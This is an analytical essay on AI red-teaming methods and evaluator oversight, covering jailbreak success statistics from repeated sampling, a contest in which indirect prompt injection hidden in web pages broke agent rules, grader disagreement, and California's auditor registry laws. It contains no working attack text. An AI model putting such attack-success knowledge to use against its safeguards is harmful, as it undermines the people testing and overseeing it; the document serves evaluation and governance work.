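Attackers gain a good deal just by repeating an attack. If an attack works once in 100 tries, an attacker who tries 392 times has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^392). Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier study had generated that many replies to each forbidden request and taken the most promising one. That study reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival method, which had only one reply per request. The two figures measure different things, so they can't show which method is better.

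Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how well repetition works on its own. They gave Meta's Llama 2 each of 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times, using no special technique but increasing the randomness of its replies. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In a large comparison of 17 attack methods, the best had scored 88 per cent on the same model. The graders weren't identical, but much of the apparent effectiveness of such methods may come from repetition.

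An average success rate can also hide large differences between methods. A rate of 1 per cent might mean that every method works one time in 100, or that one method in 100 always works. In the second case, an attacker who finds the working method and posts it online can quickly raise everyone's success rate to nearly 100 per cent. A limit calculated from random attempts does not apply to attackers who know the method.

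*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) is the organisers' account of Gray Swan's contest in the spring of 2025, which had 44 scenarios in which contestants tried to make an AI agent break a specific rule. The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. The models broke the rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios when given one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all of them when given ten. Because the replayed attacks had all worked before, these figures don't show a beginner's chances of success. They are more relevant to a determined attacker, who would also start with proven methods.

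The contest's headline success rate depends on what the organisers count. Contestants succeeded about 62,000 times in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4 per cent. The organisers reported an average of 12.7 per cent because they divided successes by user sessions, and a session could contain several attempts. Attacks hidden in material the agent read, such as a web page, succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed into the chat. Testing an agent only through its chat window would therefore have made it look much safer. Comparisons between models also need care, because OpenAI's o3 joined after contestants had had weeks of practice, which the organisers warn may have inflated its rate.

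### Estimating what two teams missed

A reader can't tell from a list of 20 flaws how many are left. If a second team works separately, the overlap between the two teams' findings can be used to estimate that number. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark the fish they catch, put them back and see what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose one red team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 6 flaws on both lists. The first team has found 6 of the second team's 15 flaws, or 40 per cent. If it found the same share of all the flaws in the system, the total is 20 / 0.4 = 50. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 flaws, so about 21 remain unfound.

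The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Five shared flaws instead of six would have raised it to 60, and seven would have lowered it to 43. Somebody also has to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw, which is hard if one team reports a broad weakness and the other a particular case of it.

Shared methods make the estimate too low. Two teams that read the same papers and use the same software tend to find the same easy flaws. If 10 flaws appear on both lists instead of 6, the formula gives a total of only 30. The teams would know of 25 and might think they had nearly finished. A flaw that appears only in a language neither team speaks can't get onto either list, so it doesn't affect the estimate.

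Dividing the subjects between teams has the opposite effect. If biologists and hackers each keep to their own subject, they may find no flaws in common, and the formula then gives no answer. An organiser who wants a usable estimate should choose two teams with different methods and ask both to examine the same subjects.

### Where testers look

Red-teamers' findings depend partly on how the organiser instructs and pays them. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment at Anthropic with 324 American crowdworkers. The workers held open-ended conversations with models of three sizes and four types of training or safeguard, without knowing which model they had. Their task was to make the assistant behave badly, on any subject they chose.

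The experiment produced 38,961 attacks, but about 50 workers made roughly 80 per cent of them. Most workers earned a fixed sum for each set of five conversations, and some saved time by reusing a template with a word or two changed. The number of independent attempts was therefore much smaller than 38,961. Anthropic's staff had found a kind of successful attack that did not appear in the workers' data. The workers also never tried to obtain harmful computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code.

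A Google team (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024, *STAR*) gave 225 red-teamers more detailed instructions for 8,360 conversations with a company model. A program wrote each assignment by combining up to five settings, such as the rule to break, how aggressive to be and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which group to target. This spread the attacks fairly evenly over the chosen groups. It also showed that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, which separate tests for race and gender would not have shown.

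Weidinger and colleagues compared samples from their own project at Google, Anthropic's crowd, the 2023 DEF CON event and conversations that real users had flagged as unsatisfactory. They sorted them into 20 themes. Anthropic's crowd supplied 797 of the 884 conversations that asked for help with malicious acts. DEF CON visitors supplied 476 of the 578 in a theme mainly about passwords and account security, and the Google project supplied 1,013 of the 1,263 about gender and race bias. Open-ended instructions did not lead to broader coverage than detailed ones.

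This is a good reason not to treat any one project as a survey of what can go wrong, but it isn't a count of shared flaws, because the projects had different aims and attacked different models. The users' complaints also differed from the projects' results. The software and image analysis theme included 426 conversations from users and only 12 from the three red-teaming projects combined. Part of the gap may be because the Google project didn't let testers upload documents.

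### Who decides that an attack worked

An existence proof convinces people only if they agree that the example is a failure. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of each of 1,000 attacks on a five-point scale. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attackers' own ratings raised it to 0.55. The researchers called this "poor to fair agreement".

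Weidinger and colleagues studied who should do the grading. Two people graded each conversation and gave their reasons, and a third stepped in if they strongly disagreed. In conversations about hate speech and stereotypes, graders from the targeted group thought the model had broken the rule in 45 per cent of cases. For other graders, the paper gives 30 per cent in its text and 39 per cent in a table. The higher figure is closer to those graders' results for each rule separately, which were both 41 per cent. The gap between the groups was clear for hate speech (50 against 41 per cent) but could have been chance for stereotypes (44 against 41 per cent).

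The attackers' identity did not significantly affect their success. On this evidence, an organiser who can match only some staff to the targeted groups should start with the graders.

Many researchers now leave grading to software. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They also ran eight automatic graders on the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models. The success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the grader and the model. All eight graders counted 918 replies as failures and 10 as successes. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that a human grader had counted as successes.

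The choice of grader could reverse the ranking of the models. OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama 3 look more vulnerable than Llama 2, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. HarmBench's classifier, another common grader, made Llama 2 look more vulnerable because it did not flag many replies to requests for fake news or fake reviews. Wan, the only human grader, saw little difference between the models, but other people might dispute the human labels used as a reference point.

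Part of the disagreement was about what counts as harm. One grader may check whether the model did what the attacker asked, while another checks whether the reply could hurt anyone. An obviously absurd fake news story would count as a successful attack for the first grader but not the second. When a grader gives marks, the success rate also depends on the cut-off. Using one grader's marks out of 5, Wan and colleagues got a success rate of 4.6 per cent when they counted marks of 3 or more, but 1.3 per cent when they counted only 5s.

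Grading errors weaken clean results too. HarmBench's classifier missed 21 of the 48 human-labelled successes. If a team used a grader with that miss rate and recorded no successes in 300 attempts, its upper limit on the success rate would rise from 1 per cent to about 1.8 per cent. False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If 10 attempts in 10,000 truly succeed and the grader wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, the results will include about 200 false successes and at most 10 real ones.

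A comparison can be unfair even when the grader is equally accurate on both systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the grader judges about 80 per cent of each system's replies correctly. It still reports a failure rate of 46 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistake on each.

The test requests may be harmless. The comparison of 17 attack methods reported success rates above 80 per cent against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricts. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the requests and thought that an answer to only one of them would clearly break the policy.

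### People against programs

Automated attackers can make enough attempts to estimate how often an attack succeeds. Each run in the 400-run experiment cost about as much as a run by a similar system, which cost 30 to 60 cents. At that price, testers can repeat an attack 100 times and report a range for its success rate. The most reliable attacker, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, fully broke into the target in 85 per cent of its runs. If 85 of 100 runs succeed, the true rate is probably between 77 and 91 per cent, whereas a single success would leave it almost unknown. But the target was a conventional system with known weaknesses, so the experiment measured the attackers' consistency more than their ability to find new weaknesses.

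*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) makes the common argument for combining software with human direction. The argument is plausible, but direct comparisons support it only modestly.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares people working with AI to teams made up only of AI agents, in a hacking competition where the targets were not AI models. It reports that on the hardest of three challenges, one team of people working with AI solved the whole first part and got much further than any AI-only team. When the people added nothing to the original challenge text, their system did about as well as the fully automated ones, which suggests that their knowledge made the difference. However, this evidence comes from one successful team on one challenge, and the AI-only teams had technical problems, such as lacking the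 administrator rights that some tools needed.

Earlier work on AI models also found human testers useful. Anthropic's standard tests had suggested that instructing a model to be helpful, honest and harmless made it much less toxic, but crowdworkers in an experiment by Ganguli and colleagues found the model about as easy to attack with those instructions as without them. Feffer and Sinha examined six red-teaming exercises, most with human testers, and concluded that each revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

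Automated attackers also produce many false findings. In one trial described in *Large Empirical Case Study*, an enhanced attacker reported 26 findings, all of which somebody had to check, and only 5 were real. *GreyZone* (2026) therefore argues that anyone evaluating an automated red-teaming service needs an explicit account of what counts as success and what evidence supports it. If a service advertises thousands of findings, most of them may be false, and its customers' staff would have to check them all.

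### The charge of security theatre

In 2024, Feffer and Sinha warned of "security theater", objecting mainly to how companies and governments presented red-teaming to the public. They drew on the six exercises and a survey of 104 research papers. Every exercise found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only half the exercises resulted in published examples of harmful behaviour, and no developer disclosed the full cost. Crowd testers had 30 to 50 minutes for each task, while two of the exercises with experts lasted six or seven months. Developers described their fixes so vaguely that readers often couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked. Feffer and Sinha feared that companies could ask for trust simply because they had done some red-teaming.

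Red-teaming may have worked even though no exercise stopped a release, because most of it is meant to find faults in time to fix them, and a company that has fixed a fault has no reason to cancel its launch. Feffer and Sinha also had only public information, and they accept that companies may do more in private. Their point about fixes is stronger, because without details outsiders can't tell whether a company repaired a model or released it with its faults. They suggest that red teams agree in advance on how much risk is acceptable. If no result would have delayed the launch, the company shouldn't present the exercise as a safety check on its decision to release the model.

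In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) criticise how red-teaming involves the public. They interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They object that such events invite the public to test systems only after companies have built them, which is too late to influence the design. They ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". They also want red teams to examine the organisation that built a model and the society that will use it, as well as the model's replies.

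Other critics agree that AI red-teaming is too narrow. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that it concentrates on technical faults in models, whereas military and security red teams have long questioned whole plans and organisations. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a study of red-teamers, found that they tend to leave context and the particular user out of their idea of risk.

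The results on hate speech give this criticism some support, since people from the targeted groups recognised violations that other graders missed. Wider participation can therefore improve the evidence, but it wouldn't make an exercise more independent, because a company can ignore a large, diverse group as easily as a small team of consultants.

Practitioners accept much of this criticism. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's team acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts work. It responds by imitating real attacks on complete products, which addresses the complaint about studying models in isolation but not the one about public influence. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still calls red-teaming an important tool for finding whether a system presents safety or security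 risks. Singh and colleagues also think prompting models for bad behaviour is valuable and public events teach people how these systems fail.

Red-teaming finds real faults, so it is wrong to dismiss the whole practice as theatre. The criticism is fair, though, when a company presents a clean result, or a list of repaired faults, as proof that a model is safe without giving readers the information they need to check that claim.

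### What a report has to disclose

Readers need several kinds of detail to weigh a red-team result. Feffer and Sinha want a report to state at least what resources the exercise used, whether it met its original goals, what the company did about the findings and what other tests the system went through. They also want it to name any significant risks that the team knowingly left untested.

| Subject | What the report should state | What a reader can't judge without it |
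|---|---|---|
| Effort | People, hours, attempts and number of distinct methods | How much a clean result limits the failure rate |
| Access | Whether testers saw internal reasoning, logs or weights, and which attack routes they could use | Whether a better-equipped attacker would do better |
| Model version | Exact model, settings and safeguards | Whether the result applies to the product on sale |
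| Attacker skill | Experience, languages, tools and knowledge of earlier attacks | Which real attackers the test resembled |
| Grading rule | Definition of success, tries allowed per goal, grader, cut-off and known error rate | Whether the reported rate means anything |
| Fixes and retests | What the company changed, who tested it again and how often | Whether the faults are still there |

It is easy to overlook which version of a model a red team tested. A reader who knew only that Anthropic's bounty hunters had failed for 3,000 hours in 2024 would have been too confident about the less strict version that followed.

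Wan and colleagues recommend checking an automatic grader against a small human-labelled sample, and using more than one grader when comparing models. These checks add fairly little work to a large exercise and would reveal the sort of disagreement that reversed the ranking of the two Llama models.

Companies often say that publishing results would help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold a working attack, at least until the developer has fixed the flaw, but a poor one for withholding the number of hours, the testers' experience or the grading rule, since these don't reveal how to carry out an attack. Feffer and Sinha make the same argument about costs.

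Retests also need enough attempts to show whether a repair worked. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent succeeded about half the time. If a repair had no effect, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about 1 in 1,000. But for an attack that had succeeded only once in 100 tries, that chance would be about 90%. Testers would then need about 300 failures in a row to be reasonably confident that the repair had made a difference.

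Even then, they would know only that the original attack had become less likely to work. An attacker who finds it blocked will change it, so testers also need time to try variations. A report should also state who confirmed each repair: the people who found the fault, the company or nobody.

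## Professional standards: what they consist of and which exist

A red-teamer who leaves all of these details out of her report breaks no professional standard, because her profession has none. A professional standard is an accepted rule on the competence or conduct of the people who do a job, with some way to enforce it. Many AI documents are called standards, and companies advertise certificates for meeting some of them, but most apply to the companies and systems being examined rather than to the examiners.

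People often run together six different things:

- A technical test standard sets out how to carry out and report a test, so that two competent testers would do roughly the same work.
- A management-system standard sets out how an organisation should run itself, for example by giving named people responsibility for each risk.
- Accreditation of a firm is a formal finding that it is competent and impartial enough to test, inspect or certify.
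- Certification of a person is a formal statement that she meets a standard, usually because she has passed an exam.
- A licence to practise is legal permission to do the work, which is illegal without it.
- A code of conduct with discipline tells practitioners how to behave and lets somebody punish those who don't.

In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard. An outside certifier had found that the company's arrangements for managing AI met the standard, but this was not a finding that Claude was safe.

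The table compares frontier-AI evaluators with two older occupations, the financial auditors of American public companies and the penetration testers whom companies pay to break into their computer systems.

| | Financial auditor | Penetration tester | Frontier-AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical test standard | Binding auditing standards | Widely used testing guides, mostly voluntary | Partial guidance, none generally accepted |
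| Management-system standard | Quality-control rules for audit firms | ISO/IEC 27001, for the firm's own information security | None written for evaluators |
| Accreditation of the firm | Registration with a national board that also inspects the firm's audits | Schemes such as CREST and, for British government systems, CHECK | None specific to the work |
| Certification of the person | Certified public accountant (CPA) exam | Practical exams such as CREST's and OffSec's | General certificates in AI auditing |
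| Licence to practise | Yes, from a state board | Rarely, though Singapore licenses testing firms | None |
| Code of conduct with discipline | Yes, and a state board can take away the licence | Yes, for members of bodies such as CREST | None that covers the occupation |

Penetration testers have most of these things without a general licensing law, largely because their customers want them. A bank that hires an incompetent tester may lose money when an attacker gets in, so it has reason to ask for a certificate. Frontier developers also want to find faults in their systems, but they hire evaluators partly to reassure other people, and a weak evaluator can do that quite well. Customer demand is therefore less likely to raise standards among AI evaluators than it was among penetration testers.

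### The documents in print

Several organisations have published standards or certificates that cover part of an evaluator's work, and others are preparing more.

| Item | What it covers | Issuer | Status in late 2026 | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies | In force since December 2023 | Certifiers, if a company wants a certificate |
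| ISO/IEC 42006 | The competence of those certifiers | ISO and IEC | In force since July 2025 | National accreditation bodies |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Red-teaming of AI systems | ISO and IEC | A draft in 2025; ISO's catalogue lists its current stage | Nobody, while it is a draft |
| AI Risk Management Framework and companion guides | Finding, measuring and managing AI risks | NIST, the US standards agency | Framework out since 2023, generative AI guide since 2024 | Nobody; use is voluntary |
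| AEF-1 | The terms on which outside evaluators work | AI Evaluator Forum | In use, with three early adopters | The adopters themselves |
| STREAM | Reports of chemical and biological tests | A group of researchers | Out since August 2025 | Nobody; use is voluntary |
| Advanced in AI Audit | One person's knowledge of AI auditing | ISACA, an association of technology auditors | Open to candidates since 2025 | ISACA, which can withdraw it |
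| Code of ethics and skills framework | Conduct and competence in AI assurance | A British consortium | In preparation | Nobody yet |

The two ISO/IEC standards in force provide for checks on both AI developers and the certifiers who assess them. A developer sets up the policies, risk assessments and internal reviews that 42001 requires. A certifier examines them, and a national body such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) can examine the certifier, using 42006 to judge whether its staff know enough about AI. These checks assess how the developer manages risk. A company could meet 42001 and still run a hacking test in an environment with an accidental internet connection, because the standard requires a process for dealing with risks but leaves the company to decide what a safe test looks like.

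The red-teaming standard, 42119-7, is the one closest to the evaluators' daily work. If ISO and IEC agree on a detailed text, a customer could put it in a contract and a court could compare a tester's conduct with it. But ISO and IEC work by consensus among national delegations, so a method usually has to be fairly settled before they can adopt it.

NIST's framework advises organisations to govern, map, measure and manage their AI risks, and its 2024 guide applies this advice to systems that generate text or images. In January 2025, NIST published a second draft of its guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. None of this advice is binding, but it has some indirect legal weight because California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to say publicly how they take national and international standards into account. Developers may still choose which standards to follow and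 how closely.

AEF-1 covers evaluators' independence rather than their skill. The AI Evaluator Forum cites it as an example of how to write down the kind of conditions its open letter demands, and lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. METR applied it in a May 2026 report on frontier risks. But an evaluator can meet such terms only if the developer agrees to them. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes, which falls well short of the letter's demand that companies allow publication subject only to limited redactions. Adoption of AEF-1 therefore shows what an organisation aims for, but readers still have to check the terms of each evaluation.

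STREAM, which draws on consultation with 23 experts, sets out what a developer's report should disclose. Its three-page template covers, among other things, which threat a test represents, how the testers drew out the model's abilities and how well people did on the same questions. Red-team results are hard to weigh partly because details like these are missing. But STREAM started with chemical and biological tests, and a developer that leaves the template incomplete faces no penalty.

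Personal certificates are the easiest credential to get. ISACA's is for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification, and its multiple-choice exam covers governance, the running of AI systems and audit techniques. The exam is sensible preparation for checking how a bank uses a chatbot, but passing it doesn't show that someone could find a fault in a training run or get a model to reveal an ability it doesn't usually show. The UK government said in 2025 that the quality of the existing certificates in AI assurance was difficult to judge and that none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS. Some may still be good, but British customers can't easily tell which.

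### Britain starts with people

In the same document, the government compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance. It could certify or register individuals, certify particular processes such as a bias audit, or accredit whole firms. It decided to start with individuals. Certifying a process is slow and expensive, which would hurt small firms, and might suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't. It also makes it harder for firms to switch to a better method later. Assurance firms offer such varied services that it would be hard to write accreditation requirements to suit them all.

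Ministers set up a consortium to do the work in June 2026, under the leadership of the Chartered Institute for IT, known as BCS. It has five tasks for its first year:

- a framework of the skills and competencies that AI assurance requires
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who follow it
- a statement of what information different kinds of assurance need
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with foreign rules, including those of the EU and the United States
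- recommendations on how assurance could become a formally recognised profession.

The proposed register may be the most important of these. A person who breaks a voluntary code loses nothing unless somebody can remove her name from a register. BCS calls a register "a likely mechanism" for showing that people follow the code, so the consortium hasn't yet committed to one. The government also distinguishes a certificate, which can come with a course, from professional registration, in which an authority assesses the skills and experience a person already has. Registration would suit frontier evaluators better, since nearly all of them learned on the job.

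The consortium's founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. None of the founders develops frontier models or has evaluating them as its main work, although the consortium also has observers and an industry advisory group. Its first framework will probably describe the large market of ordinary assurance work, but it could still be useful for frontier work. The UK Cyber Security Council, which the government offers as a model, adds specialisms to a general standard of competence and commitment for security workers, and frontier evaluation could become a specialism in the same way.

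Progress so far is modest. The trade association techUK, which runs the advisory group, held a meeting in September 2026 to mark the first anniversary of the government's plan. In its announcement of the meeting, *One year on*, techUK reported that work on the code and the framework was under way, but that the sector still had "no agreed competency framework" and no professional body to uphold standards. The government had said that creating a regulated body immediately might be premature.

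### California regulates the auditors

California has gone further in law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made the largest developers submit to outside safety audits (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting*, 2026). On 9 September 2026 he signed two laws that regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements", a phrase that is easy to misread because the requirements apply to people who conduct audits. Illinois is the state that has ordered frontier developers to be audited.

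The first law, AB 1405, tells the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The enacted text, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), puts these duties on a registered auditor:

- **Conflicts.** She may not audit a company if she has a financial, business, employment or other tie to it that would reasonably be expected to impair her independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such a tie. Nor may she audit anything that she materially designed, built or operated for the company.
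- **Jobs.** Nobody working on an audit may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while it lasts. An audit firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- **Competence.** The team must collectively have the knowledge and skills that the audit needs, and must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".
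- **Reports.** The company must get a report that covers the audit's scope, results and limits, including gaps in access, with suggested remedies where appropriate and a signed statement that the audit complied with the law.
- **Records.** The auditor must keep her reports and supporting evidence for at least ten years.
- **Whistleblowing.** She may not stop her own staff from reporting her breaches of the law to the authorities, or punish them for it.

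An engineer who left Anthropic's safeguards team six months ago therefore couldn't audit those safeguards. She could audit OpenAI, or a part of Anthropic in which she had played no material role. If she audited OpenAI, she could accept a job there the day after the audit finished, provided she hadn't discussed it during the audit. An earlier draft would have made her wait 12 months, but legislators removed that rule. The remaining rule prevents an auditor from trading a favorable report for a job, but does little to stop her from writing one in the hope of being hired later.

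The ban on unregistered work also applies only to audits that assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. It probably doesn't cover testing whether a model can hack a network, or METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. It might cover a review of whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs. Until the agency or a court settles the question, evaluators may not know whether they need to register.

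An auditor registers by supplying her contact details, the laws she audits against, any certificates she holds and a description of her methods, including the basis for any claim that they are accurate. She doesn't have to hold a certificate or pass an exam. The agency must say on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

The law treats accountants differently. A licensed accountant or firm meets its rules on independence and competence by obeying the accountancy profession's own rules, and their reports can qualify in a similar way if they cover the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate, so the state doesn't have to create a separate disciplinary system. A firm could therefore qualify under rules written for examining company accounts, though those rules forbid members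 to take on work they aren't competent to do.

Anyone may report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may investigate. A breach can lead to removal from the registry and referral to the state attorney general, but only after the auditor has had notice and a chance to correct the breach or contest the decision. The law does not require the agency to repeat a sample of auditors' work, as independent engineers did in Gujarat, so a careless audit is likely to go unnoticed unless someone complains.

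### A voluntary badge for verifiers

The second law, SB 813, lets auditors seek a higher status, that of independent verification organization (IVO). The agency grants this designation to AI auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the methods for doing so. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The agency then has until the start of 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

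The statute, as given in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider at least whether an applicant can assess risks, has technically expert staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. An IVO may take market-rate fees from the company it assesses as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the results. It can lose its status for, among other things, false statements in reports, poor records, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must also report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding that affect its independence. It may redact these reports but must describe and justify what it has removed.

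The statute's independence criterion, like Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators, covers dependence but doesn't mention other business. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic could therefore count only under the looser instruction to consider how an applicant manages conflicts. AB 1405 is stricter because it names business relationships. An agency that wanted to keep business partners out of the higher tier would benefit from copying the lower tier's wording.

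The law is unclear about whether organisations such as METR can register as IVOs. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as somebody who conducts covered audits, which check legal compliance. But a later clause says the law doesn't require an IVO to conduct compliance audits to register. Legislators seem to have wanted risk specialists to be eligible even if they never check legal compliance, but the agency's criteria will have to make that clear.

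SB 813 expressly does not require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The main incentive to do so is that, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The original bill offered a much stronger incentive. If a developer's system held the right certificate, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and an injured person would have had to rebut that presumption. Under the final version, a judge or jury can decide how much weight to give a particular audit, so a superficial one may count for very little.

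### The executive order and the November report

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward with Executive Order N-9-26. The agency must now publish the IVO requirements and criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months early. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the agency must complete the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. (A law firm's guide on Mondaq gives May for the registry in one passage but December in its list of deadlines.) The ban on unregistered audits still begins in January 2029, so registration will be voluntary for about a year.

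The order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws by 16 November. The Government Operations Agency responded with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report written with advice from the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names the four as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Hadfield has argued since 2019 that governments should license private regulators of AI, and Reich had already signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter.

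Under the report's proposals, the voluntary system would become compulsory. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and licensed IVOs would turn them into test procedures. Developers of the most advanced models would have to submit them to outside testing throughout training and use. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the IVOs would also give regulators unredacted findings, so state officials could read material that the public can't see in documents such as METR's November assessment.

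Until late August, SB 813 contained a commission and two levels of standards for assessing AI systems, a minimum level for compliance and an advanced one for safety. Legislators removed the commission and the standards, and the final law only tells the agency to consult working groups on identifying standards that already exist. If the new recommendation becomes law, California will have to write standards itself, which would bring back part of what legislators removed.

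CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes two proposals on auditors' independence. One is that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise, and the other is that it should consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting developers choose them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The Gujarat experiment suggests that assignment by the state would ease that pressure.

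The report also suggests a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. This is harder to defend. Public computing power may well be worth having, but the surcharge would tax the activity that the rest of the report is meant to encourage. It would do little harm if every developer had to buy a fixed amount of auditing, but it would give a developer deciding whether to pay for a second opinion one more reason not to.

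The recommendations are not binding, and legislators could not introduce bills to enact them before 7 December. They cover only catastrophic risk. The experts argue that a system of qualified auditors built for that purpose would later make it easier to test models for other harms, such as discrimination. Some of the structure, including the licences and conflict-of-interest rules, would carry over, but an organisation good at testing for biological weapons would need different people to test for bias.

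### The software industry's objection

BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wrote to McNerney in August to oppose SB 813. It argued that AI systems cross state and national borders, so California should support international standards instead of setting up its own regime. It said a separate designation could come to differ from accepted practice elsewhere and make the state an outlier.

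A developer that sells in California, Illinois and Europe might have to submit the same evidence to three authorities in three formats, and work with three sets of auditors with different credentials. Evaluators are scarce, so reformatting reports would take time away from testing. Small audit firms would also find it harder than large ones to qualify in every jurisdiction.

SB 813 offers some protection against this by directing the agency, as far as practicable, to align its criteria with existing professional standards and to accept reports prepared for similar purposes. BSA acknowledges the instruction to align but wants a guarantee. That is hard to give for frontier AI because there isn't yet a settled international standard for California to follow. BSA points out that the ISO/IEC committee on AI has published more than 20 standards, but the ones most relevant here cover how companies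 should manage AI or how certifiers should check that they do.

BSA's complaint about competence is stronger. The law doesn't require an IVO to have a minimum level of experience, a record of similar work, accreditation or independently validated methods. Any such requirements depend on criteria the agency has yet to write, but a state designation will impress customers and courts from the first day. Yet BSA had welcomed the removal of state-written standards that might have filled some of this gap. Its position would be consistent if international accreditation were ready to replace those standards, but it isn't ready for frontier evaluators.

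The association also fears that a voluntary audit will become compulsory in practice, since a company without one may look careless in court. It wanted a provision that going without an audit can't by itself prove negligence. Under the law, failing to meet an identified standard doesn't create liability on its own. But a company that skips an audit its competitors routinely undergo may still have to explain why, and there seems to be little reason for a court to ignore that.

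### The missing pieces

By late 2026 a developer could get its management of AI certified by an accredited firm, and an individual could get a general certificate in AI auditing. An evaluator could adopt published terms of independence, and a developer could follow a template for reporting one class of test. California had also passed rules of conduct for people who audit compliance with its laws, though the ban that gives them force would not take effect for another two years.

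There is no agreed body of knowledge for evaluating frontier AI. Aspiring accountants can look up what the CPA exam will test, and most study much the same material. Two frontier evaluators may have learned quite different things at different employers, and they have no common list to check for what they missed. The British skills framework will be a start, but it has to serve the whole assurance market.

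There is also no entry test specific to frontier work. In one well-known exam for penetration testers, candidates have nearly 24 hours to break into a set of machines and must then write a report on how they did it. No recognised exam tests whether a candidate can find a hidden ability in a model or spot a faulty reward in the records of a training run. Developers and governments hiring for these skills have to rely on candidates' past employers and publications, which favours people who have already worked at a frontier developer.

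Discipline is mostly missing as well. If a METR researcher invented a result, METR could dismiss her, but nobody could stop another organisation from hiring her to do the same job. ISACA can withdraw its certificates, but she doesn't need one to do this work. From 2029 California will be able to remove an auditor from its registry. The auditor could then no longer carry out compliance audits in the state but, on the most likely reading of the law, could still evaluate models.

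Finally, no body inspects the evaluators' own work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse, inspects the work of firms that audit American public companies, and accreditation bodies check certifiers in a similar way. California's agency will decide who can be an IVO and will read the yearly reports that IVOs write about themselves, but the law doesn't require it to inspect their files or repeat their tests. For now, a frontier evaluator's mistakes are most likely to be discovered if a rival evaluator happens to examine the same model or if the developer complains.

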